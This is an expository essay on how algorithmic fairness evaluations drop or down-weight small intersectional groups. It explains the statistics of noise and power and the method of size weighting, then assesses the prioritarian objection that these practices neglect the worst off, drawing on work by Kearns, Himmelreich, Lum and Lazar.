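# The Prioritarian Objection to Leaving Small Groups Out of Algorithmic Fairness Evaluations

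## How fairness evaluations work and how small groups drop out of them

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer models treat groups of people justly. Hospitals use models to predict which patients will deteriorate, and lenders use them to predict which applicants will repay. A model can be accurate on average but make far more mistakes about some groups than others. A fairness evaluation compares how well a model works for different groups, and evaluators summarize the differences in a fairness metric, which is a number or a pass/fail test.

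When a group has few people in the data, its results are mostly noise, so evaluators often drop the group or hold the model to a laxer standard for it. Critics object that these groups tend to be among the worst off, so leaving them out reverses the priority that justice requires. The objection is named after prioritarianism, the view that a benefit to a person matters more the worse off that person is.

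### The standard test

An evaluator starts with a model's predictions for a set of people and the right answer for each of them. The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right. Another common one is the true positive rate (doctors call it sensitivity): of the people who really have a condition, the share whom the model flags. Let m stand for whichever measure the evaluator has chosen. Then m(G) is the model's performance on the members of group G alone, and m(overall) is its performance on everyone in the data. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write the usual test like this:

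|m(G) − m(overall)| < ε, for every group G

Here ε (epsilon) is a small tolerance that the evaluator picks. If overall accuracy is 85% and the tolerance is 5 points, the model passes only if its accuracy for every group is between 80% and 90%. The test requires similar accuracy across groups, so a model fails if it serves any group unusually well or unusually badly.

Whether a model passes a fairness evaluation can depend on which groups the evaluator compares. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) gives a toy example in which men and women receive favourable decisions at the same 50% rate, and so do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. Yet darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men both do worse than the other two combinations. An evaluator who checks sex and skin tone separately will pass this model. Finding the disparity requires checking intersectional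 subgroups, which combine several attributes and often contain too few people to evaluate reliably.

### Why the groups shrink

With n yes/no attributes there are 2ⁿ subgroups. Three attributes give 8 and ten give 1,024, so with ten attributes a dataset of 10,000 people has fewer than ten people per subgroup on average. Most real attributes have more than two values, which increases the number of subgroups further. Himmelreich and colleagues describe a European case with three yes/no attributes, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, which gives 8 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups without including age.

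People are also unevenly distributed across the cells. The makers of FairFace, a collection of face photographs, tried to balance it by ethnicity, age and gender. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) counts 126 combinations of the three in it, from 2,972 images of white women in their twenties down to 22 of Middle Eastern women over 70. Gathering more data is often expensive because somebody has to establish the right answer for each new person before the evaluator can score the model's prediction.

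### Noise, significance and power

If a group has n people and a measured accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured accuracy, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. At a measured accuracy of 80%, the margins are as follows.

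| People in the group | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |
| 2,500 | ±1.6 points |

Cutting the margin of error to a tenth of its size takes a hundred times as many people. For the group of 25, the interval runs from 64% to 96%, so the model could be either poor or excellent for that group. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that measured accuracy for a group of one can only be 0% or 100%.

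The standard test treats the measured figure as the true one. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% for every group, and an evaluator checks a group of 25 people against a tolerance of 5 points. The model passes only if it gets 21 or 22 predictions right, and by chance it will miss that range about 57% of the time. If the evaluator checks hundreds of such groups, the model is almost certain to fail on at least one, even though it is equally accurate for all of them.

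Statisticians deal with this by testing the measured difference. They assume for the sake of argument that there is no true disparity (or none above the tolerance), and they reject that assumption only if a gap as large as the measured one would then be rare. The significance level, usually 5%, is the rate of false alarms they will put up with. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a disparity of a given size when it exists, and 80% is a common target. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people that a test needs. With those two conventional settings, zero tolerance and two groups of equal size, it reduces to

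people per group ≈ 7.85 × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] / (m₁ − m₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the true accuracies. To detect a drop from 85% to 70%, the evaluator needs about 118 people in each group. A drop from 85% to 80% takes about 900.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tests the same relation by simulation. Its artificial data have a fixed gap in true positive rate, with 85% in a very large reference group and 70% in a set of smaller groups that differ only in their number of positive cases. The test detected the gap about 9% of the time with 5 positive cases, 52% with 30, and 95% with 120. The paper recommends treating a group whose gap goes undetected as "unresolved", which seems right, since the test usually misses even a 15-point gap when a group has only 5 positive cases.

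Statistical significance is a property of a measured difference, so the phrase "statistically significant subgroup", which sometimes appears in writing about fairness, is imprecise. If a model has 85% overall accuracy, 50% accuracy on a group of 40 people is a significant difference, but 80% accuracy on the same group is not. The phrase usually means a group large enough for a test to have decent power, and how large that is depends on the gap the test is meant to detect. A group of 118 is large enough for a 15-point gap but far too small to detect a 5-point gap reliably.

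### Four ways of being left out

Small groups drop out most directly through a size threshold, a rule that exempts a group from evaluation when its count or share falls below a set figure. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) discusses New York City's rules for auditing hiring software, which let the auditor exclude a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. *meval*, a toolbox for medical imaging, lets the user set a minimum group size, which Sutariya and Petersen (2025) describe as the pragmatic approach. A milder option is to pool small groups. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* puts race categories with fewer than 20 patients into "Others", which leaves three groups in one of its two datasets: White, Others and Not reported. The pooled patients still count towards a result, but the average can hide that a model does well for one merged group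 and badly for another.

Size weighting keeps every group in the evaluation but multiplies each group's measured disparity by the group's share of the data before comparing it with the limit. A very large disparity in a very small group therefore has little effect on the result.

An evaluator can also include a group, give it full weight, and run a test with too little power to find anything. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, ran a warning system for three months in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia, without showing its alerts to staff. The system gave advance warning of 83% of emergencies among white patients and 57% among Black patients. The P value was .07, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time even if the system served both groups equally well. That is above the usual 5% cut-off, and the researchers counted the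 system as fair. (They also omitted subgroups with fewer than ten emergencies, so the same study had a size threshold as well.)

A 26-point gap is large, but of the 303 Black patients the unit had treated, only 15 had an emergency that the system could have predicted. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) write in *KAISEN* that for metrics that depend on the true positive rate, the number of positive cases in the smaller group matters, not its total size. They add that a clean audit can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity, and that the output looks the same in each case. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the region where data cannot overturn the presumption of fairness a "no-power zone". In the extreme case, according to *Size-adaptive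 Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), a group of a few people may yield no conclusive evidence of bias however large the gap.

Finally, the data may not record the category that defines a group. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025), a systematic review, found that 30 of 35 studies made no mention of attributes such as race, ethnicity, disability or migration background. Where records do exist, the categories can be too coarse. Wang notes that fairness research generally works with Black and White as its races and man and woman as its genders, which leaves out multiracial and non-binary people. Sometimes there are good reasons not to record these attributes. Buyl and De Bie point out that members of disadvantaged groups may prefer not to disclose them, and that exposing someone's sexual orientation or gender identity can do them serious harm. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem,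 because if the category isn't recorded, an evaluator can't identify the non-binary people in the data even if there are ten thousand of them.

### Share and count

Size thresholds and size weighting often use a group's share of the data, but for a given level of accuracy, the margin of error depends only on how many members of the group are in the data.

Groups that make up the same share of a hospital's patients can differ in size, which changes the margin of error when a model's accuracy is measured for each group. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) lists patients by race at large American hospitals. Asian patients are about 1% of the total at two of them, which is 61 people at one and 29 at the other. If a model were 80% accurate for both groups, the margins of error would be ±10 and ±15 percentage points. Black patients are 11% of the total at one hospital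 and 7% at another, but they number 267 and 263, so the margin at the same accuracy is ±4.8 points for both.

If the reason for leaving groups out is noise, a cut-off by share is therefore the wrong test. In an audit of 100,000 job applicants, the 2% rule lets the auditor ignore a group of 1,000 people, even though its accuracy could be estimated to within about 2.5 percentage points. In an audit of 500 applicants, the auditor must include a group with a 3% share, even though it has only 15 people and the margin of error is ±20 points.

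### Small, underrepresented and disadvantaged groups

A small group has few people in the evaluation data, whatever its size in the population. An underrepresented group has a smaller share of the data than of the population the model will be used on. The members of a disadvantaged group are worse off because of past or present injustice. Writers on fairness often treat these three properties as the same. None of them implies another, though Himmelreich and colleagues report that disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented in data.

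Women are the obvious example of a disadvantaged group that is not small. Wang recounts how feminist scholars argued for calling women a "minority group" so that they could use the theory sociologists had developed for racial minorities, while granting that women need not be a statistical minority to suffer discrimination. In the Philadelphia unit, poorer patients were the majority, since 554 of the 1,005 patients were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Swiss bankers, by contrast, may be a very small group in a Polish hospital's records without being much disadvantaged. A group can also be badly underrepresented but large enough to evaluate. If it makes up 40% of the population but only 20% of a dataset of 100,000 people, an evaluator can still measure the model's accuracy for its 20,000 members to within a percentage point.

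Whether a group is small also depends on the region. American Indian and Alaska Native people are about 3% of the US population but, by Wang's figures, 22% of Alaska's.

### Four theories of distribution

The moral terms used in the dispute over small groups come from distributive justice, the part of political philosophy about who should get how much of what.

Egalitarianism holds that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Prioritarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes it, gives extra weight to gains and losses for people at lower levels of well-being but attaches no value to equality as such. Sufficientarianism holds that what matters is whether everyone has enough, rather than whether everyone has the same. The maximin rule is to choose the option in which the worst-off person or group does best.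 It is closely related to John Rawls's difference principle, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains, permits inequalities so long as they make the least advantaged better off.

Fairness researchers apply these theories to groups instead of persons, as *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) does. For example, suppose there are three models and two groups of equal size. Model X is 80% accurate for both groups, model Y is 95% accurate for the first and 82% for the second, and model Z is 99% accurate for the first and 79% for the second. If accuracy is the good being distributed, a strict egalitarian picks X because it has no gap between the groups. Maximin favors Y because 82% is the highest accuracy any of the models gives its worse-served group. A sufficientarian who sets the minimum at 75%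 accepts all three models, and one who sets it at 81% accepts only Y. Z gets the most predictions right in total, but moving from Z to Y raises accuracy for the worse-served group by 3 points and lowers it for the other by 4. A prioritarian will therefore prefer Y to Z if they give a point for the worse-served group more than a third more weight than a point for the other group.

The standard test is egalitarian. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) examines the common group fairness criteria and finds that they all require equality between groups. The example also ranks groups by how well the model serves them, a shortcut the philosophers would not take. Prioritarians care about how well people's lives go as a whole, and the group that a model serves worst may be doing well in every other respect.

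## The case for evaluating only groups large enough to measure

The best-known rule for giving small groups less weight comes from researchers who wanted fairness tests to cover far more groups than they usually did. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a model that accepts every black man and white woman but rejects every black woman and white man. As in the earlier example with sex and skin tone, the model passes a test that looks at race and sex separately. The researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and it can happen by accident.

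They also found it in real data. Using crime data on American communities, they trained a model with an existing method that equalizes false positive rates (the share of truly negative cases that the model wrongly flags). The method covered 36 groups, each containing the communities above or below average on one of 18 protected attributes, and it brought the gaps below 3 percentage points. They then searched combinations of the same attributes and found a group that contained about two thirds of the communities and had a false positive rate 26 points above the overall rate. In a longer set of experiments, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, confirmed that models trained to be fair on single attributes tend to be substantially unfair to subgroups. A recent survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*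 (2026), still gives such results as the reason to add intersectional audits to ordinary ones.

The group in the crime data was large enough that an auditor who ignored every group below 5% of the data would still have found it. An audit can therefore look well beyond race and sex taken separately, and catch serious disparities, without evaluating groups too small to measure.

### Which groups to check

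Evaluators cannot check every possible group, however much data they have. If any set of people counts as a group, then the people a model got wrong are a group, and the model's accuracy for them is 0%. Evaluators who define groups after seeing the results can therefore find any imperfect model unfair to some group, which Kearns and colleagues call "overfitting" a fairness constraint.

They therefore fix in advance a family of groups defined by reasonably simple rules about protected attributes. The family can even be infinite, but it must have a limited VC dimension, which measures its flexibility as the largest number of people that its rules can divide up in every possible way. A family flexible enough to pick out exactly the people a model happened to misclassify would bring back the overfitting problem.

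Kearns and colleagues prove that searching such a family for the worst-treated group is equivalent to a standard machine learning task, which here means predicting the model's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. If a simple rule predicts the decisions well, the model treats the people the rule picks out differently from everyone else. The task is intractable in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. To train a fair model, they run two programs against each other. One searches for an accurate model, the other searches for the group with the largest violation, and the first is then penalized for that violation.

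### Size weighting

In the notation used earlier, the condition that the model has to meet is

α(G) · |m(G) − m(overall)| ≤ ε, for every group G in the family

where α(G) is the group's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues discuss the condition in essentially this form, which simplifies the original. Kearns and colleagues define it for two particular measures, the rate of favourable decisions and the false positive rate (false negatives work the same way). For false positive rates, α(G) is the share of people who are both in the group and truly negative. If a group makes up 4% of patients and half of its members don't have the disease, its weight is 2%, so the original is even more lenient towards that group's disparity than the simplified version.

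The first version of their paper set a minimum group size and a separate limit on the gap for every group above that size. A later version merged the two limits into the single product above.

The reasons are statistical. No finite sample can measure a rate exactly, so the evaluation must tolerate some gaps. Estimating a group's rate also requires enough of its members in the sample, which is impossible to guarantee if groups can be arbitrarily small. In a sample of m people, a group with share α has about αm members, so the error in its measured rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(αm). Multiplying the error by α makes it roughly proportional to √(α/m), which never exceeds 1/√m. One sample can then give a guarantee for every group in the family at once. The sample has to be larger if the family is more flexible, but its size does not depend on the size of the smallest group.

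Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and accepts half of them, and ε is 0.01. The condition then works out as follows.

| Group's share | Applicants | Largest gap allowed | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 points | ±1.4 points |
| 20% | 2,000 | 5 points | ±2.2 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 points | ±3.1 points |
| 5% | 500 | 20 points | ±4.4 points |
| 2% | 200 | 50 points (any rate passes) | ±6.9 points |

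In every row, the largest gap allowed comes to 100 applicants (2% of 5,000, for example, or 50% of 200). So the condition also limits how many decisions in any one group would have to change for the group to match the average. It is sensible to care about this number, because a 10-point gap affects 100 people in a group of 1,000 and four in a group of 40.

As a response to noise, however, the formula goes too far. Between the top row and the bottom one, the margin of error grows fivefold and the gap allowed grows twenty-five-fold. Noise alone would justify weighting by the square root of the share. And like a threshold set by share, it takes no account of the total amount of data, so someone who accepts the statistical argument should lower ε as the sample grows. (Critics also object on moral grounds, because the groups that get the most slack may be the worst off.)

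### Minimum sizes and total numbers

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, arrived at a size limit while working on models that output probabilities. Suppose members of some community are, on average, unlikely to repay a mortgage. A lender's model could give them all the same low probability of repaying, which would be right on average but would shut out those who would have repaid. A model is calibrated for a group if about 70% of the members to whom it gives a 70% chance do repay, and likewise for every other value. The lender's model is calibrated for the community as a whole. Multicalibration requires calibration for every group picked out by a large family of rules, so it also protects the creditworthy members if one of those rules picks them out.

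Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reject a stronger definition that would protect every subpopulation, because it would require essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. They imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a set of people who did better than the model predicted. The model may have failed to detect their promise, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit protection to groups that somebody could have identified efficiently from the data at hand.

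Each group must also make up at least a minimum share of the population. For a fixed level of accuracy, the number of examples that their algorithm needs is at most proportional to

log(number of groups) / (minimum share)^1.5

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this number, but lowering the minimum share from 10% to 1% multiplies it by about 32. An evaluator with limited data can therefore cover many groups much more easily than a few tiny ones. The formula is an upper bound for one algorithm, so a better algorithm might need less data for small groups, though no algorithm can learn much about a group that hardly appears in the data.

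Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, criticize size weighting because it permits very high unfairness towards tiny subgroups. But they too doubt that it makes sense to guarantee fairness for every tiny subgroup. They note that real applications typically have 10 to 20 protected attributes, and 20 yes/no attributes give about a million groups. They propose limiting how many people face a large disparity. In the simplest version, the evaluator compares each group's rate with the overall rate, measures the disparity as a ratio, and sets a limit ε on it. A model is (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair if, in a population of n people, the expected number who face a disparity larger than ε is at most nδ. With 10,000 people and δ = 0.01, the expected number can be at most 100.

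Molina and Loiseau's definition caps the total across all groups, whereas size weighting caps each group separately, and the difference can be large. Suppose the 10,000 applicants fall into 250 groups of 40, and the lender accepts everybody in half of the groups and nobody in the other half. Each group has a share of 0.4% and a gap of 50 percentage points, so its weighted disparity is only 0.002. If the audit checks only these groups, the lender passes easily at ε = 0.01, though it would fail if the audit also checked the rejected groups combined. Under Molina and Loiseau's definition, the lender fails because all 10,000 applicants face a large disparity.

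Their reasons differ from those of Kearns and colleagues. They suggest that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand may count as fair to an extent, and that it may be possible to compensate the few people affected. They also think a company would be very limited if it had to guarantee fairness for kinds of client it will almost never deal with, though the measure should change if the clientele does. These arguments are mostly about the burden of guaranteeing fairness and would apply even if the evaluator had perfect data on everybody, so they need a moral defence that the statistical argument does not.

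### False alarms

An evaluator who does test every small group has to decide what to do with the results, and many of the alarming ones will be wrong. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six formulas that condense the results for many groups into one number, such as the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, or the variance across groups. All six overstate the true differences. For the variance they derive by exactly how much:

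expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

The sampling variance is the square of the standard error, so it can never be negative, and noise makes groups look more different than they are. The effect is large when groups are small. One of their test cases has 5,000 people in 100 groups of 50, and a model that is 80% accurate for every group, so the true variance between groups is zero. The sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which is a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. With 100 groups, the best and the worst will typically measure about 28 points apart. An evaluator who saw that gap would probably conclude that the model was badly unfair.

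The usual confidence intervals do not help. Lum and colleagues computed them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data and measures how much the result varies. In 1,000 simulated audits of this model, the 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data, so an evaluator has to correct for both. With that correction, the intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time.

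Lum and colleagues then tested a model that uses a standard set of American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Some groups were tiny, such as people aged 85 to 95, who made up 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected figures showed clear differences in true positive rate between races and between age groups. After the correction, the intervals included zero. The apparent finding of unfairness had rested on noise, though this doesn't prove that the model served everybody equally well.

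They add that the exaggeration can distort comparisons between attributes. If the same number of people are divided evenly into 15 age groups or 40 language groups, the language groups are smaller and their estimates noisier, so a model will appear more unfair by language than by age even when the true differences are identical. A team with limited time would then work on the wrong problem.

Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. Lum and colleagues warn that retraining a model to remove a disparity that isn't there will probably make it less useful for every group. In one experiment on the crime data, Kearns and colleagues achieved an error rate of about 12% when they tolerated a weighted disparity of 0.025, but about 21% when they removed the disparity entirely. In later experiments, they found that they could often make large gains in fairness while reducing accuracy only a little, but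 even a small loss is wasted if the disparity was never real.

Significance tests help to separate real gaps from noise, but running many of them produces false alarms, a problem known as multiple testing. If a model were equally accurate for all 2,592 intersectional groups in the European case, an evaluator using the usual 5% significance level should still expect 0.05 × 2,592 ≈ 130 groups to show a significant disparity by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. But a stricter test requires more data. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a drop from 85% to 70% takes 118 people per group in a single test, and about 390 with this correction. That is about a million people in total, even if they are divided evenly among the groups.

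Leaving out the small groups eases both difficulties. If only 50 groups are large enough to test, the evaluator should expect two or three false alarms at the 5% level, and a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests is much milder than one for 2,592. Kearns and colleagues make a related criticism of Zhang and Neill's earlier attempt to audit all possible subgroups, which they say ran into a severe multiple-testing problem.

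Results for very small groups can also change abruptly with the size of the group. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, call this jaggedness, and it occurs because a few people can produce only a few possible scores. In the earlier example of the standard test, overall accuracy is 85% and a group's score must be less than 5 points away from it. In a group of nine people, a model that gets eight predictions right scores 89% and passes. In a group of ten, eight right gives 80% and nine right gives 90%. Both are exactly 5 points away and no other possible score is closer, so the model cannot pass for a group of ten, however well it does on that group.

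Some metrics may be undefined for a small group. For example, if nobody in the group has the condition the model predicts, computing the true positive rate means dividing by zero. For a condition that affects one person in ten, this will happen in about 35% of groups of ten.

To find the sample size at which such problems fade, Briscoe and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5 to 150 people from larger groups in criminal justice and income data, a million times at each size. They report significant bias from sample size below 50 people and negligible bias at around 100. At 100 people, the margin of error is still ±8 points at 80% accuracy, so the findings are better evidence for distrusting results below 50 than for treating results at 100 as precise. Briscoe and colleagues would rather correct the scores of small groups than discard them.

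Requiring fairness for every intersection may also impose more constraints than a model can satisfy well. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, consider a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which produce 2,520 combinations. Each combination adds a constraint, and with a thousand or more there may be no good solution, or none at all. They also find it unclear when an evaluator should stop dividing groups. Still, they see no adequate moral justification for ignoring intersections altogether.

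### Whether small groups matter less

None of these arguments requires the view that small groups matter less. Kearns and colleagues defend their size limit as necessary for estimation and make no claim about the importance of the people it affects. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that if a lender has made few loans to a disadvantaged community, there may be too little data for multicalibration to mean much. They add that preferential treatment may be appropriate where past discrimination has held down a community's incomes.

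Lum and colleagues supply much of the evidence on false alarms, but they oppose removing small groups from the analysis because doing so could marginalize those groups further. One can accept all their findings about noise and still think the right response is better statistics. Lum also co-wrote the critique by Himmelreich and colleagues.

Molina and Loiseau come closest to saying that small groups matter less, because they would sometimes accept a known disparity when it affects few people. But their limit on how many people may be affected counts each person once, so a hundred people count the same whether they all belong to one group or are spread over twenty.

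The position is most defensible as a claim about what an evaluator has grounds to report. If a hospital has tested a model on 12 patients from some group, it has little basis for calling the model fair or unfair to that group. Someone who would leave the group out of the fairness metric can still want the hospital to collect more data, or to keep doctors from relying on the model for those patients until it has done so.

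## The prioritarian objection

Critics of size limits can agree that 12 patients are too few to show how well a model serves a group. What worries them is that the model may pass anyway. A hospital that leaves the group out of its fairness metric can report a clean result and then use the model on the group's members, who may be among the people whom injustice has already left worst off. In numbered steps, the objection is:

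1. Evaluators exempt small groups, or hold models to a laxer standard for them.
2. Small groups include many of the worst off.
3. Justice forbids giving the worst off less weight than other people.
4. So the exemption is unjust.

The second premise doesn't require every small group to be badly off. If the third premise is true, an exemption that covers Swiss bankers and recent refugees is unjust to the refugees, even if it is not unjust to the bankers. The number of exempted groups that are badly off affects how serious the injustice is and what the remedy should be. If only a few are, an evaluator could keep the exemption for the other groups, but someone would have to decide which groups are badly off.

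The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that a laxer standard in an evaluation amounts to giving people less weight. This is plausible when the result decides whether a developer fixes or releases a model, because a group has little influence on that decision if poor performance for its members can't make the model fail. It is less plausible if the hospital protects the group's members in some other way, such as by telling doctors not to rely on the model for them.

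"Worst off" also has to mean the same thing in both premises. Prioritarians usually mean the people whose lives are going worst, while writers on algorithmic fairness usually mean groups disadvantaged by injustice, which include some people who are doing well. If the second premise were true only of disadvantaged groups and the third only of people with the lowest well-being, the conclusion wouldn't follow.

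### Minimal justice

Himmelreich and colleagues defend a version of the third premise that they call minimal justice. It requires the standard of fairness to be no lower for disadvantaged groups than for others. They describe it as a weak form of prioritarianism because it requires giving the disadvantaged at least equal weight, but doesn't require giving them greater weight.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the ordinary, stronger form for two groups. A prioritarian chooses the decision rule that maximizes

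k × U(worst-off group) + U(better-off group), with k > 1

where U is the expected benefit to a group's members. Minimal justice is about standards in a test and not about sums of benefit, but in these terms it would allow k to equal 1. In the earlier example, a prioritarian with k = 2 has to choose model Y, which does better for the worse-served group, over model Z, which gets more predictions right in total. Minimal justice permits either choice.

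The critic only has to persuade evaluators that disadvantaged people shouldn't count for less than others. Calling this premise prioritarian is a little loose, since someone who thinks that everybody counts equally could accept it too, but that makes it useful to the critic.

Size weighting seems to fail even this test. By Himmelreich and colleagues' arithmetic, an ε of 0.01 allows a gap of 10 percentage points for a group with 10% of the data and a gap of any size for a group with 1%. Even a 100-point gap for the smaller group gives a weighted disparity of 0.01, which is within the limit. A model that is 90% accurate overall could therefore be wrong about every member of the smaller group and still pass.

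The weighting can also point developers towards the wrong problem. Suppose a hospital's model is 85% accurate overall, and ε is still 0.01.

| Group | Share of patients | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted disparity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 82% | 3 points | 0.015 | Fail |
| Recent refugees | 1% | 30% | 55 points | 0.0055 | Pass |

The hospital has to do something about the 3-point gap and can ignore the 55-point one. Each point of disparity counts fifty times as much for women as for refugees. (A defender can reply that the smaller gap affects more people. With 10,000 patients, 3 points is 150 women and 55 points is 55 refugees. The critic therefore has to hold that the number of people affected isn't all that matters.)

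Statistical noise doesn't justify this result. In a database of 100 million patients, a 1% group has a million members, so an evaluator could measure the model's accuracy for them to within about 0.1 points, yet the model would still pass however large the gap. A significance test with too little power is different because it can miss a disparity for lack of data. If the 26-point gap in the Philadelphia hospital's warning system is real, more years of data should reveal it. Under size weighting, a model can pass even when everyone knows about the disparity.

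Minimal justice applies to the standard a group actually gets, even if the reasons for size weighting are purely statistical. A formula based on size treats equally small groups of refugees and bankers the same, so the simplest way to comply with it is to hold models to one standard for every group.

### The incentive to collect less data

Himmelreich and colleagues also object that size weighting can penalize a developer for collecting more data on a badly served group. In their example, a model has a gap of 0.70 (70 percentage points) for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted disparity is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007, which passes at ε = 0.01. The developer then collects more data until the group makes up 20%. Now the weighted disparity is 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14, and the model fails by a wide margin, although it treats the group exactly as it did before. (The 2024 preprint misprints the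 second figure as 0.014, which would also be a fail.)

The example keeps the gap fixed at 0.70. In practice, adding people whom the model serves badly also lowers the overall average, which brings it closer to the group's own score. If m is accuracy and m(rest) is the model's accuracy for everyone outside the group, then

weighted disparity = α(G) × (1 − α(G)) × |m(G) − m(rest)|

The group in the example starts about 71 points behind everyone else, so the second figure should be about 0.11 instead of 0.14. The argument still holds, because α(1 − α) rises until a group makes up half of the data. The incentive therefore exists for any minority, and a small amount of data can trigger it. If a dataset of 10,000 people includes 100 from the group, adding 45 more group members changes the result from a pass to a fail.

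Most developers would also use the new data to improve the model. Suppose retraining cuts the difference between the group and everyone else from 71 points to 10. With the group at 20% of the data, the weighted disparity is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.016, and the model still fails despite being much better. A developer who had neither collected the data nor improved the model would have passed.

Kearns and colleagues partly answer this by defining a group's share as its share of the population that the data come from, which doesn't change when an evaluator collects extra records. An evaluator who oversamples a group can weight its records back down to the population share. But when Kearns and colleagues train a model, they treat the dataset itself as the population, and so does any evaluator who only counts records. Under the population definition, a group that makes up 1% of the population also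 stays at 1% however much data the evaluator collects, so unless the evaluator lowers ε, no evidence about that group could make the model fail.

Size thresholds create a similar incentive near the cut-off. Under New York's 2% rule, an auditor can exclude a group that makes up 1.9% of the data but loses that option after collecting a few more records from that group.

Himmelreich and colleagues tested the incentive on subsampled datasets to compare results from smaller and larger amounts of data. The results were mixed, which isn't surprising because collecting data can affect the outcome in opposite directions. A larger sample is less noisy, which will often shrink the measured gap. If the whole dataset grows evenly, the group's share stays the same and the developer gains from the extra data. The weighting only works against a developer who raises the group's share, which is what someone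 worried about that group would do. The incentive is therefore mathematically possible, but it is unclear how often real developers would face it. Minimal justice is the better argument against size weighting, since it would apply even if nobody responded to incentives.

### Predictive justice

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, defend a principle that, unlike minimal justice, requires people to work harder for disadvantaged groups. As formulated in a handout for a conference talk on the paper, the principle is that a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for systematically advantaged ones.

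Suppose a model is 90% accurate for an advantaged group and 80% accurate for a disadvantaged one, and that retraining would change these figures to 89% and 86%. The original model is unjust under the principle, because the disadvantaged group could gain 6 points while the other group lost 1. If the only alternative were 70% and 81%, the loss would presumably be disproportionate, and the principle would give no reason to reject the original. So Lazar and Stone can accept a 10-point gap that nobody can close without disproportionate loss, and object to a 2-point gap that a developer could close without any loss. The standard test uses a fixed tolerance and ignores the losses that closing a gap would cause.

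Lazar and Stone think that predictions are subject to their own moral norms, separate from the norms for decisions. Lazar argues in a seminar abstract that worse performance for systematically disadvantaged groups can be grounds for moral criticism of a model independently of its downstream effects. They are arguing against two groups of people. One group says that abstract fairness criteria are a distraction and that people should try to build just societies. The other says that model builders should concentrate on performance and leave the social harms to policymakers.

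The argument that a prediction can be unjust, apart from what people do with it, starts from the empirical claim that the tools people use to understand the world, from sensors and censuses to medical research, work better for the better-off. On this account, the people who make these tools treat the experience of advantaged groups as normal and optimize for it. Worse performance for everyone else is then partly a result of background injustice and also helps sustain it. If this is true, developers have a backward-looking reason to give priority to disadvantaged groups, to remedy past wrongs, and a forward-looking reason, to avoid taking part in the habits of thought that sustain injustice.

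How serious the injustice is depends on how avoidable the underperformance was. Some of it may arise only because risk is distributed differently in different groups, a problem statisticians call inframarginality. Suppose a model gives everybody's exact risk of a disease and flags anyone above 50%. In one group, half the members have a 5% risk and half have a 95% risk. In another, half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. The model will be right about 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, and nobody could do better with the same information. Lazar and Stone think the predictive injustice is less serious in such cases.

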